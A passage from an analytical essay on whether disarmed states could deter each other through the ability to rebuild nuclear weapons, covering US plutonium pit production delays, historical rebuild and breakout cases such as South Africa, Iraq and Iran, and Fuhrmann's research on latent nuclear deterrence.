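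Since 2018 the plan has been to make 30 cores a year at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Congress also set interim minimums of 10 cores in the 2024 fiscal year, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026, and that the NNSA would not say whether it had met the requirement. It cannot have met the 2024 minimum, because the agency approved the first core the day after that fiscal year ended.

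The number of cores Los Alamos produces is secret. ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 4* quotes the laboratory's director, Thom Mason, explaining that anyone who knew it could work out the number of new warheads. Mason did say that the laboratory had met or exceeded all its production objectives in the previous year. But in April 2026 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, told a congressional committee that Los Alamos had "just begun" production, according to Salem (2026) in *EnergySec*. The two statements could both be true if the objectives were low.

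Targets have meanwhile risen quickly. In a memo that February, the NNSA's head of defence programmes, David Beck, told Los Alamos to aim for 60 cores a year by the end of 2028, with capacity for up to 100. Liang (2026), in *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*, describes the memo alongside official findings that work on the original target of 30 was already late. Salem (2026), in *Williams*, reported that by August the NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, was speaking of 100 cores by December 2028, but he gave no current rate. The agency has also studied making up to 80 a year at Los Alamos and 125 at Savannah River, though Liang (2026), in *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*, notes that national policy remained 30 and 50.

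Savannah River has not made anything yet. The NNSA expects to finish the plant between late 2031 and mid-2035, and in October 2026 it set a budget of $23.5 billion for the main building alone, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). Williams had told senators in May that the project's timeline and budget were not acceptable. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found in *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) that the combined delays on the NNSA's major construction projects had grown from 9 years in its 2023 assessment to 30 years by June 2025. It blamed management, suppliers and rising costs.

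It is hard to judge how much of this slowness would carry over to an emergency. The United States has been able to tolerate delay because it has thousands of warheads and their existing cores are in good condition. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, concluded in 2026 that plutonium is ageing slowly and that the changes seen so far cast no doubt on the weapons' performance. The government has also lost time to environmental review. In 2024 a judge ruled that the NNSA had not properly studied the environmental effects of its plan, and *NNSA Holds Pit Production Hearings* (Liang, 2026) describes the five public hearings that followed in May 2026. A president facing a nuclear-armed cheat would presumably try to waive such procedures.

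But rushing could also cause delays. In "The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits", published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Spaulding and Asplund (2026) object that the NNSA is speeding up before the project has proved reliable. They want more restraint for the sake of safety and arms control, but their objection also matters for rebuild times. The 2011 mistake closed the country's only core factory for years, and a second accident during a race to rearm could do the same.

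The time needed to make new cores is also a problem for the most ambitious versions of weaponless deterrence. At 30 cores a year, a state would need ten years to make 300. At 80 a year it would need nearly four, and at 205 a year, the highest combined rate the NNSA has studied, about a year and a half. RAND's virtual abolition called for many hundreds within months. The United States could do that only if it had kept its old cores or built a factory far larger than any it now plans.

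### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name for a classified material in some American warheads, including the W76, a submarine missile warhead. The United States made it in the 1980s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began planning to refurbish the W76, and found that it could no longer produce Fogbank. It had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

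The weapons complex had to work out the process again, nearly from the beginning. The first results did not match the original, and by 2007, when refurbishment was supposed to start, officials regarded the situation as a crisis. The complex had an acceptable material in 2008. Ford says the scientists did not at first know why their last attempt had worked. Later they found that an accidental feature of the old process had improved the material without anyone noticing. Better records might not have helped, since the original workers did not know about this feature and could not have written it down.

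The cost was modest by the standards of the weapons complex. GAO reported in 2009 that the NNSA had spent $69 million on the production problems and that the first refurbished W76 had slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. The NNSA disputed part of this account, saying in answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation that Fogbank was not the cause of delayed deliveries to the Navy.

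The auditors' criticism of the Fogbank programme was about management, although people often cite the case as proof that weapons knowledge disappears. The NNSA had foreseen the risk and drawn up a plan to deal with it, then failed to carry the plan out properly. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that poor planning and incompetence mattered at least as much as a shortage of trained staff or modern buildings. The Center was arguing against senators who wanted new weapons and new plants, but the audit supports its argument. A better-run programme would still have had to rediscover the process, but could have started early enough for the delay not to matter.

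*U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (Department of Energy, 2026) describes a newer case. In November 2026 the NNSA cleared its Y-12 plant in Tennessee to resume making an alloy used in American warheads, after two weapons laboratories had examined the process and the finished material. The United States had relied on old stock for the previous 20 years. That is the length of the gap in production, not the time the restart took, so the case is little help in estimating rebuild times. It does show that a country that had kept its laboratories open could recover the skill after two decades, and that a stock of old material can hide the loss of the ability to make more.

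### Exact copies and simpler weapons

In all these cases the Americans were trying to reproduce something exactly. The new cores and the new Fogbank had to behave like the old ones in warheads designed to get as much power as possible from very little weight. Engineers had to prove this without a nuclear test and under modern safety rules. Some of the experts Ford interviewed doubted that a workforce that had never built or tested the current American designs could reproduce them quickly.

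A state that only wanted a working bomb could relax most of these conditions. It could choose a design that tolerates small differences between components, and it might accept more danger to its workers. One of Ford's interviewees asked, "Are you trying to rebuild an F-22 from scratch? Or just a biplane?" Ford suggests that a rearming state might do both, first quickly making some easy-to-build weapons to respond to the state that cheated, then adding more advanced ones over the following years.

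The American record gives no estimate of how long a simple bomb would take to build. Such a bomb would be big and heavy, so it would probably have to be carried by aircraft, and a few of them might not be much of a threat to a country with good air defences. The defences that Schell wanted against cheats would also work against the first crude weapons that a cheat's victims built in reply. The victims could then have to wait for more advanced weapons, which would take longer to build.

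### South Africa

South Africa shows how quickly a state can build a simple bomb once it has the fissile material. In a 1994 history of the country's programme, the physicist David Albright found that engineers had a device nearly ready to test in 1977 but lacked the enriched uranium for it. The enrichment plant took about two more years to produce enough. With a staff of a few hundred, the programme later built six bombs for delivery by aircraft, and it never carried out a confirmed nuclear test.

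South Africa had dismantled its bombs by 1991. It gave up the components but kept the enriched uranium, the ingredient that had taken longest to make. Its engineers melted the uranium down, and the government opened it to IAEA inspection. In 2015 the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, put the stock at about 220 kilograms and reported that the United States had repeatedly failed to persuade South Africa to give it up.

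Going by the figures for Iraq, a state in that position would need between several months and two years. South Africa in the early 1990s might have rebuilt faster, because the people who had built the bombs were still of working age and the design was simple. After 35 years most of them must have retired, so the country would have to train a new team, but it would not have to wait years for uranium as its first team did. South Africa is probably the best example of a state that disarmed sincerely and completely, yet it did not make its rebuild time nearly as long as it could have.

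### Iraq

Iraq had a large secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended it. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Saddam Hussein had begun to rebuild the programme after inspectors left in 1998. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented because it found the evidence inadequate.

IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002. The following March, their director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme in three months of searching. He added that Iraq's industrial capacity had deteriorated substantially at most of the sites they visited, because foreign support had ended, many skilled people had left and nobody had maintained the equipment consistently. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that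 searched the country for banned weapons, reported in 2004 that Saddam had ended the programme in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to restart it had progressively decayed since then.

The Iraqi scientist Mahdi Obeidi buried enrichment documents and a few components in his garden in 1991 and handed them to the Americans in 2003. Hidden plans like these make people doubt disarmament, but during those 12 years the organisation that could have used them fell apart.

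Iraq is the clearest case of a weapons capability fading, and it supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's view that documents are much less useful without experienced people. But Iraq was under sanctions and intermittent bombing, and inspectors spent years destroying its equipment. A rich former nuclear state with a healthy civil industry would lose its skills more slowly. Iraq also had less expertise to lose, because it had never finished a weapon.

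### Iran

Most public estimates about Iran concern the breakout time, not the rebuild time. Before Iran accepted interim limits in 2013, American officials put the breakout time at two to three months. The 2015 nuclear agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was meant to lengthen it to at least a year and keep it there for at least ten years. Iran agreed to run far fewer enrichment machines and to give up nearly all its enriched uranium. The one-year target was a political judgement about how long other governments would need to notice a breakout, confer and respond.

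The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the agreed limits in 2019. By early 2023 the American estimate had fallen to about 12 days, and in May 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency said it was probably less than a week.

Estimates for an actual weapon were much longer. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, told Congress in March 2023 that Iran would need several more months once it had the material. In June 2025, days before the United States joined Israel's attack, CNN reported an American intelligence assessment that Iran was up to three years from being able to build a weapon and deliver it to a target. American intelligence agencies believed that Iran had not decided to build one.

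Enrichment was thus no longer the slowest step. Once the breakout time was a matter of days, shortening it further hardly changed the date of a first bomb. Levite and Dalton quote Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, who said in 2024 that a car needs a chassis, an engine, a steering wheel and a gearbox, and that Iran had made the engine and the gearbox, each for its own purpose. The parts of a bomb, like those of a car, still have to be made to fit together, and that work and the missile probably account for much of the difference between Milley's months and CNN's three years.

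Officials disagreed about how far the strikes of June 2025 had set back Iran's nuclear program. A preliminary Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, which leaked within days, put the delay at a few months. CIA director John Ratcliffe said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. In early July, the Pentagon's spokesman estimated the delay at one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

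These statements conflict less than they appear to, because Grossi was talking about restarting some enrichment and Ratcliffe about rebuilding large plants. The rebuild time also depended heavily on whether Iran could still reach the highly enriched uranium it had before the strikes, about 440 kilograms, which inspectors could not account for afterwards. If it could, most of the enrichment work was already done and a small plant might be enough to finish it; otherwise Iran would have to start again with much less material. Damage to buildings was the easiest to see from above but perhaps the least useful for estimating the rebuild time. Israel had also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists, and nobody outside Iran could say how far their colleagues could replace them.

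### Why management can matter more than technology

In 2012 the political scientist Jacques Hymans pointed out that nuclear programmes had become slower over time, even though later ones had better computers, more published science and sometimes foreign suppliers. This suggests that technology does not set the pace. Successful projects that began before 1970 took about seven years on average, and those that began later took about 17. By Hymans's count, all seven countries that launched a dedicated weapons project before 1970 got the bomb, but only three of the ten that did so afterwards succeeded.

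Readers can roughly check the averages against commonly cited dates. Historians disagree about several of these dates, especially for Israel and India, because governments seldom announce the start of a bomb programme.

| Country | Start | First test or weapon | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | 1954 | 1960 | 6 |
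| China | 1955 | 1964 | 9 |
| Israel | about 1957 | about 1967 | 10 |
| India | 1964 | 1974 | 10 |
| South Africa | 1974 | 1979 | 5 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | about 1987, or 1998 for a test | 15 or 26 |
| North Korea | about 1980 | 2006 | 26 |

The seven earlier projects average 6.7 years, very close to Hymans's figure. The three later ones average about 15 years if we count Pakistan's project as finished when it could first assemble a weapon, and 19 if we count to its first test. Seventeen is a fair summary, but a single case can change an average of three a lot. South Africa was as fast as Britain, and without North Korea the later average would drop to between 10 and 16 years.

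Hymans argues that a bomb project needs thousands of skilled people to cooperate for years and report problems honestly. Governments with strong professional institutions tend to let them. In states where everything depends on the ruler's favour, leaders set impossible deadlines, move people around and reward those who promise most, until scientists stop reporting problems honestly. More money and imported equipment do little to help. Libya bought enrichment equipment from A.Q. Khan's network, and much of it was still in boxes when inspectors arrived in 2004.

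The slowdown may also have other causes. Since 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty and export controls have made it harder to buy what a programme needs, and having to hide the work slows it further. Most of the states that tried later were also poorer. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist who studied Iraq and Libya, agrees with Hymans that weak institutions hurt both countries' programmes. But she finds that Iraq nearly succeeded, whereas he thinks Saddam's interference had done severe damage long before the war. Management is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 7 years and 17, but it helps explain why countries with similar equipment have had such different results.

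All of Hymans's cases are first attempts, so his averages don't measure rebuild times. A former nuclear state would already know that its designs worked and might still have material and staff. But rebuilding would require many specialists to work well together, and the Fogbank affair shows that a rich democracy can manage this badly when nothing seems urgent. The Manhattan Project had a wartime budget and a clear chain of command. A state that rearmed in fear of a rival might recover some of that wartime drive, or its leaders might panic and interfere.

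Mazarr worried that dictatorships would rebuild faster than democracies, because no legislature or pressure group could get in their way. He may be right about weapons kept in pieces, since reassembling them mostly requires giving orders to a trained crew. But Hymans's evidence suggests that dictatorships would be slower if they had to rebuild factories and train new people, because the work may take a long time when nobody dares to contradict the leader.

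## Whether the ability to build a bomb deters attack

No group of nuclear powers has disarmed and then relied on the ability to rebuild, so nobody can test weaponless deterrence directly. The nearest evidence comes from countries that could make nuclear weapons but had none, while other countries were armed. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, counted 31 countries that had developed enrichment or reprocessing plants between 1939 and 2012, only ten of which went on to build a bomb. If latent capability makes rivals more careful, the effect should be visible in these countries' histories.

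### How a threat to arm is supposed to work

In March 1977 General Ivan Kukoč, a senior Yugoslav commander, warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. Yugoslavia had reactors and a small reprocessing plant but no bomb. Kukoč said that whether it started making one depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, has collected many such threats and built a theory around them. In *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann (2024) calls the strategy latent nuclear deterrence and describes three ways it might work.

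In deterrence by proliferation, a state threatens only to acquire nuclear weapons. That would hurt a rival even if nobody fired them, because a nuclear-armed country is harder to invade and may take more risks. An official in Japan's defence ministry once said that if a North Korean missile hit Japanese soil, even without a nuclear warhead, "the process of building nuclear weapons will begin". In deterrence by delayed attack, the state threatens to finish a bomb and use it in the same war. Fuhrmann puts Schell's plan in this category. He thinks the threat can work despite the delay, since governments usually turn to nuclear weapons late, when a long war is going badly. In Vietnam, President Nixon's nuclear alert of October 1969 came about four years after the first American combat troops arrived.

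Deterrence by doubt relies on a rival's fear that the bomb may already exist. Fuhrmann's example is Iraq, which began a crash programme after invading Kuwait in August 1990 and hoped to have a weapon by the following April. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition forces, wondered whether Iraq might use a nuclear device on his troops as they crossed the desert. He went ahead with the attack, and the war was over by the end of February. The case shows that a latent capability can worry a commander without deterring an attack.

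Fuhrmann sets out the difficulties in the book's first chapter, *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*. A delayed punishment is easier to overlook, escape or discount. Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in little more than a month in 1939, and no latent state today could build a bomb that fast. Leaders may also discount a rival's future arsenal because somebody else will be in office when it appears. Carrying out the threat would be expensive for the state that made it and would probably bring sanctions. The capability may also provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered attacking a rival's nuclear plants.

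He concludes that latent deterrence can work only if the state can make fissile material and its rivals know it. Having this ability shortens the time needed to build a bomb. It also signals that the state is serious, because the plants are costly and attract foreign pressure. In the early 1980s Belgium could have built a bomb about as quickly as Argentina, but Belgium had closed its reprocessing plant while Argentina was working on enrichment, so other governments worried about Argentina and not Belgium. The stakes must also be high, or nobody will believe the threat to build a bomb. For example, nobody expected Japan to build one when Russian military aircraft briefly entered its airspace in January 2006.

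The remaining condition is reassurance, which means rivals must believe that the state will not build a bomb if they leave it alone. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a rival would count the state's getting a bomb as a loss of 100. If the rival trusts the state, it might put the chance of a bomb at 2 per cent without an attack and 60 per cent after one. Attacking then adds 58 to its expected loss, which is a strong reason to hold back. If the rival thinks the state is already on its way to a bomb, it might put the chance at 70 per cent without an attack and, because bombing would destroy some of the plants, 40 per cent after one. Attacking then reduces its expected loss by 30. The rival's beliefs therefore determine whether the same capability deters an attack or encourages one.

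A state that convinces everyone it has no bomb gives up deterrence by doubt. Fuhrmann thinks reassurance is usually worth that loss, because he expects states that race for a bomb to gain less influence from their plants and to run a much greater risk of attack.

### What the statistics show

Fuhrmann and Tkach ran an early test of whether latency deters. For pairs of countries in each year from 1945 to 2000, they measured how often one started a militarised dispute with the other, counting threats and shows of force as well as fighting. After controlling for military power, type of government, distance, alliances and existing rivalries, they found that a country with at least one working enrichment or reprocessing plant, however small, was nearly 40 per cent less likely to be the target. The result held when they also controlled for active weapons programmes.

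A 40 per cent cut in the risk of attack is useful but falls well short of guaranteeing safety. If a country had a 1 per cent chance of being attacked each year, the cut would lower its chance of at least one attack over ten years from about 10 per cent to about 6 per cent. Fuhrmann and Tkach called their findings far from definitive.

Two years later Mehta and Whitlark, also political scientists, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from similar material. Counting only violent disputes, they found no sign that latent states were attacked less. Latent states were more likely to start disputes themselves, and the United States was more likely to impose sanctions on them. Mehta and Whitlark concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". Later studies are similarly divided, which suggests that the answer depends heavily on which disputes researchers count and how they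 set up the comparison.

It is difficult to judge whether latency deters attack by comparing countries that have it with countries that do not, because those in danger have the most reason to acquire it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country in a dangerous region has a 10 per cent chance of being attacked each year without latency and an 8 per cent chance with it, while a country in a safe region has a 1 per cent chance either way. If four-fifths of latent countries are in dangerous regions, their average risk is 6.6 per cent. If only a fifth of the other countries are, their average risk is 2.8 per cent. Latent countries would be attacked more than twice as often as the others, even though latency reduced the risk for those in dangerous regions.

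Selection can also make latency look like a better deterrent than it is. Many latent countries, such as the Netherlands, built their plants for civil industry and faced little threat of attack. An enemy may bomb a country before it becomes latent, as Israel did when it destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and the data do not count such an attack as a failure of latent deterrence. Levite and Dalton distinguish capability that a state has accumulated by accident from capability it has sought as a weapons option, but a measure based on plants treats the two alike.

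In *Reaping Rewards* (2024), Fuhrmann tried to deal with these problems by following the same countries over time. He and his collaborators built a database of about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries. He used it to measure how four things changed after a country became latent: fatal military disputes, international crises, agreement with other countries on foreign policy, and the number of American troops it hosted.

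The test Fuhrmann has described most fully concerns foreign policy. It covers pairs of rivals from 1946 to 2010 and uses their votes at the United Nations to measure how closely they agreed. Fuhrmann matched pairs in which one rival became latent with otherwise similar pairs in which neither did, then compared how agreement changed in each, a method called difference-in-differences. If agreement rose from 50 to 57 in the first pair and from 50 to 52 in the second, the estimated effect of latency would be the extra 5 points, a gain of 10 per cent. Lasting differences between the pairs, such as one being in a more dangerous region, cancel out because the method compares changes.

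When the new latent state showed restraint, agreement rose by 8 to 12 per cent and stayed higher for at least six years. When it was racing for a bomb, agreement fell by 10 to 32 per cent. Fuhrmann reports a similar split for the other outcomes. Restrained latent states had fewer international crises, and their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. Those allied with the United States eventually received more American troops. Unrestrained latent states deterred far less reliably and faced arms races and a significant risk of preventive attack.

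This is better evidence than a simple comparison, and the difference between restrained and unrestrained programmes may explain why earlier studies disagreed. But votes at the United Nations are only indirect evidence about decisions to go to war. The method also cannot separate the effect of latency from that of other changes at the same time. For example, Argentina announced in November 1983 that it could enrich uranium, after telling Brazil's president in advance. Relations between the two countries had been improving since about 1980, and Argentina returned to democracy a few weeks after the announcement. If they agreed more afterwards, the enrichment plant was probably not the main reason.

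Restraint is the hardest part to measure. Fuhrmann classified programmes by what the latent state was doing, but his theory depends on what its rivals believed, and officials in the same government often believed different things. For this reason, he regards the statistics as secondary to his twenty case studies. Some of those show only that leaders thought their own plants deterred others, and leaders who have paid for an expensive programme may misjudge its effect on rivals. A secret Brazilian document of 1978 claimed that nuclear capability increased the country's bargaining power, and Spanish officials in the 1980s thought theirs deterred countries in North Africa.

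### Allies as the audience

A latent state can also use the threat of building a bomb to press a friendly country for more protection. In a 2025 article for War on the Rocks, Fuhrmann recounts that in 1973 Spain showed Henry Kissinger a study concluding that Spain could build a nuclear weapon quickly. Spain was not yet in NATO and was signaling that Washington should do more to protect it. Japan and West Germany used the same approach during the Cold War.

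Tristan Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) finds that some states won concessions from superpowers by threatening to acquire the bomb, but that many others tried and failed. His earlier *Atomic Leverage* (2017) suggests this is because a state bargaining with Washington needs a moderate amount of latency. Nobody believes a state with too little could build a bomb, and there is no point in offering concessions to one with so much that nobody believes it would stop. Fuhrmann thinks Volpe is too pessimistic about states that can already make fissile material. He argues that they can still reassure others by keeping to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and avoiding work that has no civil use, such as preparing a test site.

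Volpe and Fuhrmann are partly discussing different tasks. Volpe writes about states that want concessions, while Fuhrmann's mostly want to be left alone, which is usually easier to achieve. More importantly, they agree that a threat to build a bomb achieves little without a believable promise not to build one if the other side complies.

Japan in October 2006 is the favorite example of latency's supporters. After North Korea's first nuclear test, Shoichi Nakagawa, the ruling party's policy chief, called for a debate on whether Japan should have nuclear weapons. Visiting Tokyo a few days later, Condoleezza Rice promised that the United States would meet the "full range" of its commitments, which was widely understood to include nuclear weapons. Ford is probably right that Japan's latency made Washington more eager to reassure it, and this fits Fuhrmann's finding about troops. But Rice visited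 Seoul on the same trip, and an American secretary of state would probably have reassured Japan after a North Korean test even if Japan had lacked the ability to build a bomb.

In the same events, Japan's latency clearly failed to stop North Korea from testing. South Korea was in a similar position, and Fuhrmann argues that its reactions mattered little to the North, which was more worried about the United States. A threat to arm in reply works poorly on a government that already believes it faces a nuclear enemy.

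Using latency to pressure an ally can also go badly. When South Korea tried to buy a French reprocessing plant in the 1970s, the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, advised Washington to tell Seoul that the whole security relationship was at stake. South Korea gave up the purchase. Both governments knew that South Korea needed American protection more than the United States needed it to refrain from building a bomb.

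### India and Pakistan before 1998

India and Pakistan in roughly the decade before May 1998 resemble two rivals in a disarmed world more closely than any other case. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan could probably assemble one by about 1987, but neither openly tested a weapon until May 1998. During that decade, each believed the other could have usable weapons within days, and no great power had committed to defending either country with nuclear weapons.

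India and Pakistan had fought three wars between 1947 and 1971, and they then had two serious crises without fighting a fourth. In the winter of 1986–87 India held a huge military exercise, Brasstacks, near the border. Pakistan moved forces in response, and the two governments then negotiated a withdrawal. During the crisis A.Q. Khan told an Indian journalist that Pakistan had the bomb. The interview, which people often cite as a nuclear threat that worked, was not published until March, after the two sides had agreed to pull back.

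The second crisis came in the spring of 1990, during an uprising in Indian-controlled Kashmir. The United States was alarmed enough to send Robert Gates, then deputy national security adviser, to both capitals. The political scientist Devin Hagerty later argued that the possibility of nuclear retaliation had made both governments cautious, even though neither had deployed weapons or detailed plans for using them. Others who studied the crisis doubted that either side had intended to go to war. Both views are hard to prove because governments leave few records of why they did not go to war.

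Hagerty's argument is plausible, and it is probably the best evidence that nearly assembled weapons can deter attack to some extent. But Woolsey estimated that India and Pakistan were only days from assembled weapons. They had more than factories and blueprints, so their capabilities were much closer to Mazarr's virtual arsenals than to O'Hanlon's dormant laboratories.

Indian planners considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the early 1980s, when Pakistan was clearly working towards a bomb but did not yet have one. Fuhrmann's theory predicts this danger for an unrestrained programme. The danger later eased, and in 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Disarmed states could copy that agreement, which cost nothing and has lasted.

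The ability to build a bomb did not keep India and Pakistan from arming. India's test in 1974 made Pakistan more determined to get a bomb, and in 1998 each tested openly within weeks of the other. A year later they fought a limited war at Kargil in Kashmir. Open weapons did not obviously keep the peace better than latency had, though one small war proves very little about which worked better.

### Iran

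Iranian leaders had long expected their nuclear programme to protect them. Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, a former president, said that once Iran had mastered the fuel cycle its neighbours would draw the proper conclusion, and that attacking Iran would be "foolhardy". The regional conflict that began with Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023 tested this expectation. According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), it was the first regional war in which Iran was a threshold state.

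Iran made its threats openly. In April 2024, as Israel and Iran exchanged direct attacks, a Revolutionary Guard commander responsible for protecting nuclear sites said Iran might revise its nuclear doctrine if Israel threatened those sites. In May, an adviser to the supreme leader said Iran would change the doctrine if Israel threatened Iran's existence. Fuhrmann, in the War on the Rocks article, judged that Iran was also relying on the other two forms of latent deterrence, delayed attack and doubt.

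For a while in 2024, Iran's ability to build a bomb may have seemed to be deterring attacks on its nuclear sites. Israel responded to Iran's missile and drone attack in April with only a small strike, and before Israel's larger strikes in October, President Biden publicly opposed attacking the nuclear sites. But Iran's other defences were weakening. Israel had badly damaged Iran's ally Hezbollah in Lebanon, the October strikes hit Iranian air defences, and Bashar al-Assad, another ally, fell from power in Syria that December. On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear plants, scientists and military commanders, and nine days later the United States bombed the main enrichment sites.

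*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* treats the strikes as proof that Iran's strategy failed, and it is hard to disagree. It is less clear what the failure means for latent deterrence in general. Iran met two of Fuhrmann's conditions. It could make fissile material, and nobody doubted it. Levite and Dalton quote former US energy secretary Ernest Moniz and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, both calling Iran a threshold state. The stakes were also extremely high.

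Iran fell short on reassurance. It had run a weapons programme until about 2003 and was enriching uranium to a level that no other country without nuclear weapons had reached, as Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, noted. American intelligence agencies believed that Iran had not decided to build a bomb, but Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, who was deciding whether to attack, believed that it had. Six months earlier, Fuhrmann had cited Netanyahu as an example of how officials in one country can disagree about another's intentions.

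Fuhrmann's theory can therefore explain the attack, but the argument is circular if a latent state's success in reassuring its rivals is inferred from whether they attacked it. That success has to be judged before the rivals' response is known. A careful observer in 2024 would probably have judged that Iran had reassured its rivals poorly, which counts in Fuhrmann's favour.

Other parts of Fuhrmann's theory did worse. He had argued that a country with working enrichment plants would usually have a dispersed programme that was hard to destroy, and that attackers would hesitate to hit running plants for fear of spreading radioactive material. He gave Iran's Fordow plant, deep under a mountain, as an example of a protected site. He also wrote that no reasonable leader would try to eliminate a country's nuclear expertise by assassinating its scientists. But Israel and the United States attacked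 working plants, including Fordow, and Israel deliberately killed scientists as part of its campaign. They thought the attack worthwhile even though it did not wipe out Iran's knowledge.

Iran did not carry out its threat in the following months either. It suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July, and European governments restored UN sanctions in September. Perhaps Iran could not build a bomb quickly, or feared that trying would bring another attack. Either would be an example of the weakness that Fuhrmann calls escaping retaliation, in which the attacker uses the delay to prevent the punishment.

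On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, beginning a much wider war and killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Fuhrmann had warned in his book that latent capability is least useful against an enemy that wants to remove the leadership, since the state must then finish a bomb before the operation ends. Iran was further from a bomb than it had been in spring 2025, and its enemies had already learned that they could strike it without nuclear retaliation.

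The Korea Economic Institute's *How the War in Iran Reshapes South Korea and Japan's Nuclear Strategy* (2026), published two weeks into the war, called the war a verdict on latency. It warned that South Korea and Japan might be close enough to a bomb to alarm their adversaries but not close enough to deter them. It also said Iran had failed to achieve latency, which seems wrong. Before June 2025 Iran had more latency than almost any other country without the bomb, and that was a large part of why it was attacked. The warning applies less well to Japan, which has an American alliance, decades of inspections and no neighbour that seems to be planning to attack its reprocessing plant.

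In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (August 2026), Fuhrmann revisited his argument of the year before. He kept the three conditions and still thought that Germany, the Netherlands and Japan were particularly well placed to meet them. All three can make fissile material, and few foreign observers, if any, think they are secretly building a bomb. This is consistent with the theory, but it shifts the strategy to countries where success would be very difficult to detect. If nobody attacks the Netherlands in the next twenty years, there will be more obvious explanations than its enrichment plant.

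A month earlier, Levite and Dalton treated Iran as one case of a wider phenomenon. In a foreword to their essay, Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, names Pakistan, Taiwan, South Korea and North Korea as earlier cases and expects more countries to approach the threshold, intentionally or not. Whitlark and Mehta (2019) had also expected latency to spread, partly because the non-proliferation rules permit the technology. Morell's main worry is that outsiders must judge both a state's progress and its intentions, with little room for error.

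None of the four states in the earlier cases stayed at the threshold. Pakistan and North Korea went on to build weapons, and American pressure pushed Taiwan and South Korea back. Japan has stayed close to a bomb for decades, but it got there largely through civil industry and under American protection. Weaponless deterrence would require several great powers to stay at the threshold indefinitely, deliberately and without a protector.

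### What carries over to a disarmed world

Fuhrmann thinks his findings give some reason to believe that disarmed powers could still deter one another. He adds that his book alone cannot settle whether the world would be safer without nuclear weapons, and that latency would not be enough against a fast invasion unless the defender was within days of a bomb. This is a fair reading of his evidence, but several of the effects he found depend on other countries having nuclear weapons.

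Spain and Japan had leverage over Washington because the United States could offer them nuclear protection, which no country could offer in a disarmed world. Much of the calm around latent states such as Germany and Japan also comes from the American arsenal that protects them, so their record is weak evidence of how safe they would be without it.

A first bomb would also be worth more in a disarmed world. If Iran had built one in 2025, it would have faced Israel's arsenal and an American one thousands of times larger than its own, whereas a state that built one in a disarmed world would have the only one. The threat to arm should therefore frighten rivals more than it does now, which helps deterrence, but it would also give them a much stronger reason to attack before the bomb was ready. In the earlier example with invented numbers, raising the loss from 100 to 500 increases the deterrent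 effect from 58 to 290 if rivals trust the state, and increases the temptation to attack from 30 to 150 if they don't.

Inspectors could help with those beliefs, since an abolition treaty would presumably give them far more access than they had in Iran. The proposed virtual arsenals would make their job harder, because Fuhrmann counts avoiding work with no civil use as a sign of restraint, and both Schell's agreed preparations and Mazarr's stored warheads involve such work. A state that trains crews to assemble bombs may be content to leave them unassembled, but its rivals would have to take that on trust. Israel declined to trust Iran in this way, even though Iran had no known assembly crews.

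Most of this evidence also concerns deterring attack, whereas Schell's argument depended mainly on the ability to rebuild deterring other states from arming. The evidence on that question is thinner and somewhat mixed. Fuhrmann finds that restrained latent states discouraged their rivals from building nuclear weapons. But the best-known direct threat failed. In 1961 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, said that Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. Israel built them, and Egypt, which could not make fissile material, never did. The former nuclear powers would be much better able than Nasser to carry out such a threat, at least while they maintained the necessary skills and plants.

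## Whether cheating would be seen in time and rebuilding could survive attack

A former nuclear power could respond to a rival's breakout only if it detected it early enough and its own plants survived long enough to produce a weapon.

### Time to act and the monopoly window

Suppose that state A breaks out in secret and state B starts rebuilding on the day it finds out. Let *a* be A's rebuild time, *b* be B's, and *d* the detection lag, which runs from the start of the breakout to its discovery. A has its first weapon at time *a* and B has its first at time *d* + *b*, so:

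- time left to stop A = *a* − *d*
- monopoly window = *d* + *b* − *a*

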